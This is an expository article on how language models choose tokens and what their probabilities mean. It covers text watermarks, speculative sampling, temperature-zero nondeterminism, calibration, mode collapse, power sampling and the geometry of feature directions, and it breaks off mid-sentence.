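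Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that providers had until December 2 to bring older models into compliance, and that OpenAI has focused its watermarking efforts on images and audio. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models as old as Claude Opus 3. It warns that changing the sampling settings can make the watermark unreliable for six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be partly because a low temperature would reduce the key's influence on which word is drawn.

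The same limit applies to short, factual or exact text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no choice for the key to influence. The same goes for the "4" after "2 + 2 =". If the model gives "4" a probability of 99.9 percent, one layer of the tournament can move it only to between about 99.8 and 100 percent. Code has many such tokens. When Claude corrects the grammar of a human text, it chooses only a handful of words, which may be too few for the watermark to be detected.

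Anthropic writes that it doesn't apply the watermark where the output has to be exact. A scheme that preserves the distribution hardly needs this rule, because it has almost no effect on such tokens. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic switches the watermark off below some level of uncertainty, or which version of SynthID-Text it uses. Outsiders also can't test Anthropic's claim that the watermark doesn't affect quality, since nobody outside the company can generate the same text with and without it. Access to the detector is limited, mainly to organisations such as regulators, media and independent researchers.

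A positive result suggests that Claude processed the text at some point, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it.

### Speculative sampling

A change in the draw can also make a model faster. A large model spends much of its time reading its weights from memory, so it can score several positions in one pass in little more time than it takes to score one. But it needs the earlier tokens before it can score the later ones.

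In speculative sampling, a small, fast model guesses them. It proposes a few tokens in a row, and the large model computes its own distribution at each of those positions in a single pass. Let p be the large model's probability for a proposed token and q the small model's. The program accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/q)

and moves on to the next proposal. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is proportional to max(p − q, 0). If it accepts every proposal, it draws one more token from the large model's distribution, which it has already computed.

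The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, however poor the small model is. Suppose only two tokens are possible:

| Token | Large model (p) | Small model (q) | Chance of acceptance if proposed | Leftover (p − q, if positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The small model proposes "grey" 40 percent of the time, and the program always accepts it. The small model proposes "overcast" the other 60 percent of the time, and the program accepts half of these proposals, or 30 percent of all draws. When the program rejects "overcast", in the remaining 30 percent of draws, it produces "grey" instead, because only "grey" has any leftover probability. In total, "grey" comes up 40 + 30 = 70 percent of the time and "overcast" 30 percent, which matches the large model's probabilities.

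*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) proves that speculative decoding preserves the target model's distribution, whatever the target and draft distributions are. If the target model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q, the token is drafted and accepted with probability min(p, q) and comes from the leftover draw after a rejection with probability p − min(p, q), which add up to p.

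Without the correction on rejection, the program would redraw from the large model's full distribution, and "grey" would come up 40 + 0.7 × 30 = 61 percent of the time instead of 70. This approximate variant is still widely used, according to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026).

A small model that predicts the large model poorly doesn't change the distribution, but it reduces the speed-up. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the acceptance rate as the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, which measures the overlap of the two models' distributions. In the example, the rate is 70 percent. If each proposal independently had that chance of being accepted, a run of four proposals would produce about 2.8 tokens for each pass of the large model.

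Speculative sampling uses more random numbers than a plain draw, so the same seed can produce a different text even though the distribution is the same. Developers who also want a watermark have to combine the two procedures. Sander and colleagues do this by using one key for the small model's proposals and a second key for the replacements.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

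At temperature zero, the draw uses no random numbers, yet the same prompt often produces different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to rounding in the calculation of the logits.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

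Thinking Machines shows that the usual calculations for generating text don't depend on the order in which a graphics processor's cores finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit. The variation therefore doesn't come from cores adding up their results in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought.

The order of additions depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control.

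In this case the distribution does change, but only slightly. Suppose the top token's logit leads the runner-up's by 0.001, and rounding puts the runner-up ahead by 0.001 instead. At a temperature of 1, this shifts each token's probability by at most 0.05 percentage points, but at temperature zero the model picks the other token, and the rest of the text continues from it.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

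The solution is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. This requires changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, for instance, a program that has to split a sum over 1,000 positions can always use pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces according to how busy the processor is. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

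The fix slows generation. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard program, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved attention routine. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, soon added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of the normal mode, and only one distinct output in each test of the deterministic mode.

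The same rounding differences affect reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the weights. If the two programs compute slightly different probabilities, the model trains on answers drawn from a different distribution than the one it is updating. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers did not correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, and also when the researchers reweighted the answers to compensate for the mismatch.

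## Do the probabilities say how sure the model is?

The next-token distribution, which sampling rules and watermarks start from, reflects both how sure the model is of an answer and how many ways there are to write it. A top probability of 45 percent can mean that the model has no clear answer, or that it has a clear answer and several ways to write it.

The reason lies in the training loss. Suppose that token i follows a certain passage in a share q_i of its occurrences in the training text. The average cross-entropy loss on that passage is

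−Σ q_i log p_i

and it is lowest when every p_i equals q_i. If "grey" follows 70 percent of the time and "overcast" 30 percent, the loss is 0.61 for a model that gives them 70 and 30 percent, 0.69 for one that gives them 50 percent each, and 0.76 for one that gives them 90 and 10 percent. The best prediction is whatever people actually write, including their errors and their different ways of putting things.

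Suppose a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?" with "William Shakespeare" 45 percent of the time, "Shakespeare" 30 percent, "It was Shakespeare" 20 percent and "Christopher Marlowe" 5 percent. No first word has a probability above 45 percent, yet the model names Shakespeare 95 percent of the time. The entropy is 1.19 over the four wordings but only 0.20 over the two authors. To measure how unsure the model is about the author, one first has to add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing.

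### How closely do models match their training text?

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models with the frequencies that minimise their loss. He used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. For any passage in that text, the empirical probability of a next token is

count(passage followed by the token) / count(passage)

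Izzo used a sorted index of the text to count how often any string occurs without scanning everything. Most passages of 20 or more tokens occur only once, and such passages would have dominated a random sample. He therefore drew 83,963 passages evenly from different lengths (1 to 64 tokens) and frequencies, so his percentages describe this balanced sample and not ordinary text.

He measured the gap by the total variation distance, half the sum of |p_i − q_i| over all tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. For a fifth of the passages, the distance was at most 0.0056. For another group, it stayed close to 1 even at the end of training. The distance generally shrank with larger models and longer training, but the two largest models are hard to compare with the rest because of a mistake in their initial weights.

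The best matches were mostly templates and code. For example, the line that introduces an answer on question-and-answer pages occurs about 7 million times with practically the same continuation. Many of the worst matches were passages that occur once or twice. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so its empirical distribution gives one token 100 percent. The model spreads its probability over many tokens, which is surely more sensible.

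Models also match the frequencies poorly on some common passages with many possible continuations. One is a fragment of Java code that stops just before the name of a variable. It occurs 14,151 times, but the distance is 0.79. The empirical entropy is 5.74, the same as for about 310 equally likely tokens, and the model's entropy is 6.91, the same as for about 1,000. Counting noise can't explain a gap that large. Among passages with at least 10,000 occurrences, the correlation between empirical entropy and distance was 0.81 for the largest model. Models therefore match the frequencies worst where the next token is most uncertain, though they did better on longer passages.

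Chance in training explains part of the gap between small models and the data. Two 70-million-parameter models trained with different random starts and data orders differed more from each other, on average, than from the data. In larger models, the difference from the data was greater than the difference between models.

Izzo also tested whether the softmax bottleneck was responsible. He gave each passage its own freely adjustable hidden state of 2,560 numbers, the size used in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and trained these states together with an output matrix to match the empirical distributions. The result, though limited to rank 2,560, came much closer to those distributions than even the largest model did, so the rank limit doesn't explain the models' poorer match on this sample.

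However, the comparison favours the table, because the table had to fit only about 84,000 passages, while a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions in training and has to compute every hidden state from text. About a sixth of the passages occur fewer than ten times, so fitting them closely partly reproduces chance patterns in the data. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more passages.

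### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 75 percent are right, and 40 answers with 60 percent confidence, of which 55 percent are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A low error doesn't require knowledge. A model that guesses among four options and always reports 25 percent is perfectly calibrated.

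Pretraining should produce some calibration, because a consistently overconfident model could lower its loss by spreading its probability more widely. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from tokens to groups of answers with the same meaning. Its theory predicts that calibration over meanings should emerge if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed over the groups. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference optimization. It also doesn't cover answers that follow a chain of reasoning, since the model may not be able to predict where the reasoning will lead.

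The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which compared the model before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Pooling answers over several paraphrases hardly improved the base model's calibration, which suggests it was already well calibrated on each wording.

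On mathematics problems, however, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model tested, nearly always from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then raised confidence and made the overconfidence worse. The base models' poor calibration would fit the theory's exception for long reasoning.

The damage can also be very small. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for sycophancy. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its calibration error was only 0.006 higher than the base model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the title overstates the result. Rescaling the outputs afterwards cut the calibration error of every model in the study by 40 to 64 percent.

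Several incentives push post-trained models towards overconfidence. Reward models, which stand in for human judges, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for benchmark scores rewards guessing.

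### Why post-trained models repeat themselves

A post-trained model asked for a joke about coffee may tell the same one five times in a row, which researchers call mode collapse. A study by Liu, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traced this to direct preference optimization and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety. After direct preference optimization, all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. This may be an improvement for factual questions, but it is a loss for jokes and stories. Changing the sampling rule often doesn't restore variety, according to *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026).

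Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward for an answer has two parts:

reward = quality + c × log p_base(answer)

Here p_base is the pretrained model's probability for the answer, used as a measure of how typical the answer is, and c is the strength of the bias.

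To test this, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of c was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

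Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best distribution for the biased reward is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + c/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. If γ were 5 and the base model told one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, the new model would tell it 32 times as often as the other.

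The test supports the bias itself better than its role in mode collapse, though typical answers may simply be clearer, which a correctness score doesn't capture. The estimate of c comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly gives a γ of 6.7. For an answer of 100 tokens, however, c has to be divided by 100, which gives a γ of only about 1.06. Sharpening that weak might still matter over long answers, but it seems unlikely to make a varied model always tell the same joke.

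Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by one measure. Part of the benefit comes from just asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as, or slightly worse than, just asking for all possible answers.

Mode collapse isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate, and that further supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

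### Asking for a random number

A request for a random number is a clean test because there is no fact to be sure or unsure about. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. The post-trained versions gave 7 much more often than other numbers, and their answers deviated from uniform roughly ten times as much or more. In lists of ten numbers, the post-trained versions also avoided repeats, which a truly random list usually contains.

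This predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and countered the most likely move. With perfectly random play, wins and losses would balance out. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap was 50 points for Meta's post-trained version.

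Repeated sampling gives only rough estimates, so Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated each number's probability from the model's token probabilities. He multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number by the probability that the model then stops, because "1" could otherwise be the start of "17". In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, the total variation distance from uniform was 0.135 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.966 for the tuned version, out of a maximum of 0.967. When its answer had to begin with "Answer:", the tuned version gave 17 a probability that rounds to 100 percent.

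Tuned models also avoid round numbers. Base models gave multiples of ten about their fair share, while tuned models gave them at most 12 percent of that share. Top-p sampling at 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so the distortion is in the distribution itself. One weakness of the comparison is that the base models were prompted with two worked examples and the tuned models with a chat instruction.

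Pretraining doesn't quite reward uniform numbers, either. People also favour 7. In a classic set of experiments that Ansari cites, 28 percent of 1,770 people picked it from the digits 0 to 9. A model that perfectly imitated their answers would pick it just as often. Models show similar biases when they simulate coin flips, and *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a prompting method to reduce them.

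In the dice test of *Verbalized Sampling*, asking the model for one roll at a time gave an average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fair die of 0.926. Asking for a list of rolls reduced this to 0.058, and asking for their probabilities as well reduced it to 0.027. A model that nearly always rolls the same number can therefore still describe a fair die when asked for a list of rolls with their probabilities.

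### Sharpening whole answers

Concentrating probability can also be useful. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by making solutions more frequent that the base model already considers likely. If so, a better sampling method might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing whole answers from the power distribution

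p_γ(answer) ∝ p(answer)^γ

with γ above 1. Lowering the temperature to 1/γ seems to do the same thing, but it raises the probability of each token to the power γ separately and rescales at every step. This ignores how many ways there are to continue.

Suppose a solution can begin with "Factor" or "Guess". "Factor" has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. "Guess" has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each of its complete answers has a probability of 0.2.

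| Complete answer | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor" and its continuation | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| "Guess" and any one of its continuations | 20% | 23% | 14% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first words, which gives 0.16 for "Factor" and 0.36 for "Guess", so "Guess" becomes even more likely. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete answers, which gives 0.16 for "Factor" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "Guess", so "Factor" becomes the more likely first word.

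Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because it requires a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the model's probabilities for both. It does this ten times per block, which uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Karan and Du set γ = 4 and compared the results with those of a model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a programming test.

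| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain. The comparison with GRPO on HumanEval is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since the training contained no programming and Phi became worse at programming. But power sampling kept more variety than GRPO, and it solved more MATH500 problems when the models had many attempts at each.

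Faster versions soon followed. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many candidate texts in parallel, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping others. It reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times as fast.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines how sharpening can worsen answers when a program takes a majority vote over many of them. Suppose eight solutions with a probability of 4 percent each lead to the right result, one solution with a probability of 15 percent leads to a wrong result, and thousands of rare solutions lead to many different wrong results. Sharpening with γ = 2 raises the right result from 32 to 36 percent, so a single draw is right slightly more often. But it also raises the most likely wrong result from 15 to 64 percent, so that result wins the vote. The right result loses because its probability is divided among several solutions, just as the probability of "Shakespeare"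 is divided among its wordings.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that these methods sample from the power distribution. With γ = 4, almost every change that Karan and Du's algorithm accepted made the text more probable. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the final texts had only six different beginnings. A much simpler method did about as well. It generated 16 texts at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, replaced them with copies of the four most probable. With this method, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 70.6 percent for Power-SMC and 63.1 percent for low temperature alone.

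They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4 percent, up from 76.9 percent with Power-SMC, but Phi-3.5-mini scored 3 points lower than with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen began producing answers that were far too short. Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a sampler that matches the distribution closely is more likely to produce short answers, whether or not they are right.

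## Are features directions in the hidden space?

The hidden state h has to encode every feature that matters for the next word. According to the linear representation hypothesis, it encodes each one along a direction. If two texts differ in just one feature, their hidden states should differ by a multiple of a fixed vector. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, should be able to read the feature, and adding the vector to h should change the feature.

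These three properties need not go together, since a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies the feature.

The hypothesis goes back to older networks that gave every word a single vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors of "woman" and "man" pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference between "queen" and "king". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" therefore gives a vector near "queen". In a language model, both the token vectors w_i in the output layer and the hidden states of texts could show this pattern.

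### One direction for words and another for texts

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a direction for each kind. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the gender of the person a word refers to. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

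A concept has output direction u if the difference between the two token vectors in every matching pair is a positive multiple of u. For gender, w_queen − w_king and w_woman − w_man would both be positive multiples of u.

A concept's context direction comes from pairs of texts. For gender, one pair is "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text must make a female word more likely than the first does, without affecting any separable concept. If subtracting the first text's hidden state from the second's gives a positive multiple of the same vector v for every such pair, v is the context direction.

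A toy model with two dimensions shows why u and v can differ. Its token vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The output direction is (1, 0) for female and (1, 1) for French. The table shows how adding various vectors to h changes the odds.

| Vector added to h | Odds of "queen" against "king" | Odds of "roi" against "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | × 2.72 | × 2.72 |
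| (1, −1) | × 2.72 | unchanged |
| (0, 1) | unchanged | × 2.72 |

Adding the output direction for female also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1) changes only the gender, so (1, −1) is the context direction for female. The context direction for French is (0, 1). In general, a concept's context direction v must have a positive inner product with its output direction u and an inner product of zero with the u of every concept separable from it.

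Park and colleagues prove that the output direction works as a probe:

log(p_queen / p_king) = α u · h

Here α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words. The result follows from the formula for log-odds, with α u in place of w_queen − w_king. They also prove that steering with the context direction v makes the concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of separable concepts unchanged.

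### The causal inner product

The ordinary inner product treats the toy model's two output directions as 45 degrees apart, though gender and language have nothing to do with each other. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, under which the output directions of separable concepts are at right angles. It has the form

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ M b

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Their main theorem states that multiplying a concept's output direction by M gives its context direction, provided that there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

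To find M, they assume that learning one concept's value for a random vocabulary word reveals almost nothing about a separable concept. For instance, knowing that a word is French barely helps you guess whether it refers to a woman. This assumption suggests using the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix as M. The covariance matrix records how the vectors' coordinates vary together. In the toy model, it has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), so M has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). M turns (1, 0) into (4, −4) and (1, 1) into (0, 4), which are multiples of the two context directions.

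Using this M amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching and squeezing it until the token vectors vary equally in every direction. In the whitened space, u and v point the same way and ordinary angles apply. But the assumption leaves d numbers free in the choice of M, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest option without a principled reason.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, gender, four pairs of languages, and common versus rare synonyms. For each word pair, it subtracted one word's vector from the other's and checked whether the result pointed the same way as the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The match was much clearer than for random word pairs in every concept except the relation between a thing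 and its part.

The directions for most concepts were nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product, and many of the exceptions had plausible explanations. Capitalisation, for instance, was related to most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

The direction from French to Spanish, computed only from word pairs, also separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction didn't. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers found the French-to-Spanish direction without using any hidden states.

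In the steering test, the text was "Long live the" and the top prediction was "king". As the researchers added more of the context direction for female, "queen" became the top prediction and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. The steering test adds less evidence than it seems to, because adding αv shifts the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by α(w_queen − w_king) · v, whatever the text is. With v = Mu, this shift is α times the number that the researchers had already measured in the test on word pairs.

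The method covers only the last layer, and only concepts that show up in pairs of single tokens. Truthfulness has no obvious pairs of this kind. A pair can also fit several concepts, as with "king" and "queen", which are also chess pieces.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many features, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent such a feature by a vector whose length also matters. In the whitened space, the vector ℓ_animal should have the same inner product with every animal word. Dogs and parrots are equally animals, so whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals shouldn't change the amount of "animal":

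ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

In conference slides, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) predict that the difference between "mammal" and "bird" is at right angles to the difference between "animal" and "plant". They also predict that the vectors for the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. With four members, this is normally a tetrahedron.

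To check this, the researchers estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They found the predicted right angles in Gemma 2B. The published version of the paper (2025) adds results for LLaMA-3.

### Meaningless groups give similar shapes

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and polytopes are trivial in a space with so many dimensions. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's hidden state, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so they are almost at right angles. Whitening brings real token vectors closer to right angles too. The polytopes are also unsurprising, because a random vector in such a space almost never lies inside the convex hull of a few others.

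Critics ran the original code on emotion words and on groups of unrelated objects. Joy appeared to be at right angles to sadness, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The groups of unrelated objects produced right angles and polytopes much like those of the animals, and so did a random, untrained output matrix.

A right angle can arise without reflecting any meaning. Suppose whitening has given "teapot", "glacier" and "violin" the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the group's vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the step from the group to "teapot" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The inner product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the hierarchy formula requires, and this result depends only on the group containing "teapot".

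Park conceded in a reply that the paper's first version lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version added them. When the researchers paired concepts with random parents, the right angles disappeared, so high dimension alone doesn't explain them. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words but kept the nesting of the groups, the right angles remained, which matches the teapot example. The most informative test used separate sets of words to estimate the parent and child vectors. The right angles then disappeared in the shuffled version but remained in the real one.

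This makes a good case that the model's vectors reflect the hierarchy. Park's answer on the polytopes is weaker, because he points to how the vectors are defined but gives no test in which meaningless groups fail to form polytopes.

He also objected that the critics' plot of joy and sadness left out the vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, far from the zero that the plot suggested. But the same calculation would give 0.71 for two unrelated vectors of equal length, and the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. Whitening therefore does seem to hide that joy and sadness are opposites.

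A theorem about geometry can also hold for any set of vectors. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines a concept by its attributes. "Bird" would be the region where the amounts of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed their thresholds. He proves that such regions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation. But any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even one filled in at random, so evidence about language models has to come from tests of whether the directions recover the right attributes.

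### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined layers besides the last and included names that span several tokens. They studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the hidden state of the child to that of the parent. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that hidden states of places in Japan should share.

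They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. They measured how often the right parent's direction had the largest inner product with the child's hidden state. They also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one, for example to make it continue "Paris is part of" with "Germany". The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. The comparison method is a support vector machine, a standard way of fitting linear probes.

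| Domain | Right parent, linear map | Right parent, comparison | Answer changed, linear map | Answer changed, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68 | 55 | 67 | 58 |
| Research topics | 52 | 36 | 35 | 20 |
| Persons | 89 | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| Organisations | 93 | 72 | 57 | 35 |
| Organisms | 72 | 55 | 57 | 28 |

The comparison method even had access to some of the test data. The model could already answer every example correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the failures don't simply reflect missing knowledge.

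The maps worked best when the researchers restricted them to about 150 to 250 dimensions. A map fitted on one domain could often identify parents in another, but it was much worse at changing answers there. A direction that a probe can read may therefore differ from the one the model uses. Qwen3 14B showed a similar gap within single domains. On examples shared by all four models, its maps found the right parent for 80 percent of organisms but could change the answer for only 12 percent.

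Sakata and colleagues also report that the parents' directions form a similar overall shape in every domain and a different one in ordinary text. This evidence is less convincing because the directions had gone through the linear maps, while the hidden states of nouns from ordinary text had not. Part of the similarity across domains may therefore come from the maps.

### The same outputs fit many geometries

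The outputs can't show which angles and lengths are the right ones. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every hidden state h by Ah, and replace every token vector w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then

(Ah) · (A⁻ᵀw) = hᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ w = h · w

Every logit stays the same, and so does every probability.

In the toy model with "king" and "queen", let A turn (h₁, h₂) into (h₁, h₁ + h₂). A⁻ᵀ then turns (w₁, w₂) into (w₁ − w₂, w₂). The output direction for female remains (1, 0), but the one for French changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The angle between them grows from 45 to 90 degrees, yet no experiment on the outputs could detect the difference. The training loss is also the same for both versions, because it depends only on the probabilities.

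A cosine similarity between two feature directions is therefore meaningful only if the researcher has a reason to prefer one inner product, such as the assumption behind the causal inner product. Real models do have some preferred coordinates. For example, the final normalisation fixes the length of h before the learned weights rescale it, and most matrices A would not preserve that length.

One alternative is to measure distances between the output distributions, which A can't change. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It argues that a flat geometry can't capture the semantic structure of the space, and proposes a method called "dual steering". The dissertation *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as changing a target concept while affecting others as little as possible.

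### What stays fixed

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows how the hidden states of two models are related if the models give the same next-token distribution after every text. Suppose both models have d-dimensional hidden states, and in one of them the hidden states span all d dimensions and so do the differences between token vectors. Then one model's hidden states are the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix A.

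Such a matrix can change angles and lengths but keeps parallel vectors parallel. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" in one model, it is parallel in the other. The outputs alone reveal whether this is so, because the vectors are parallel exactly when some nonzero number β satisfies

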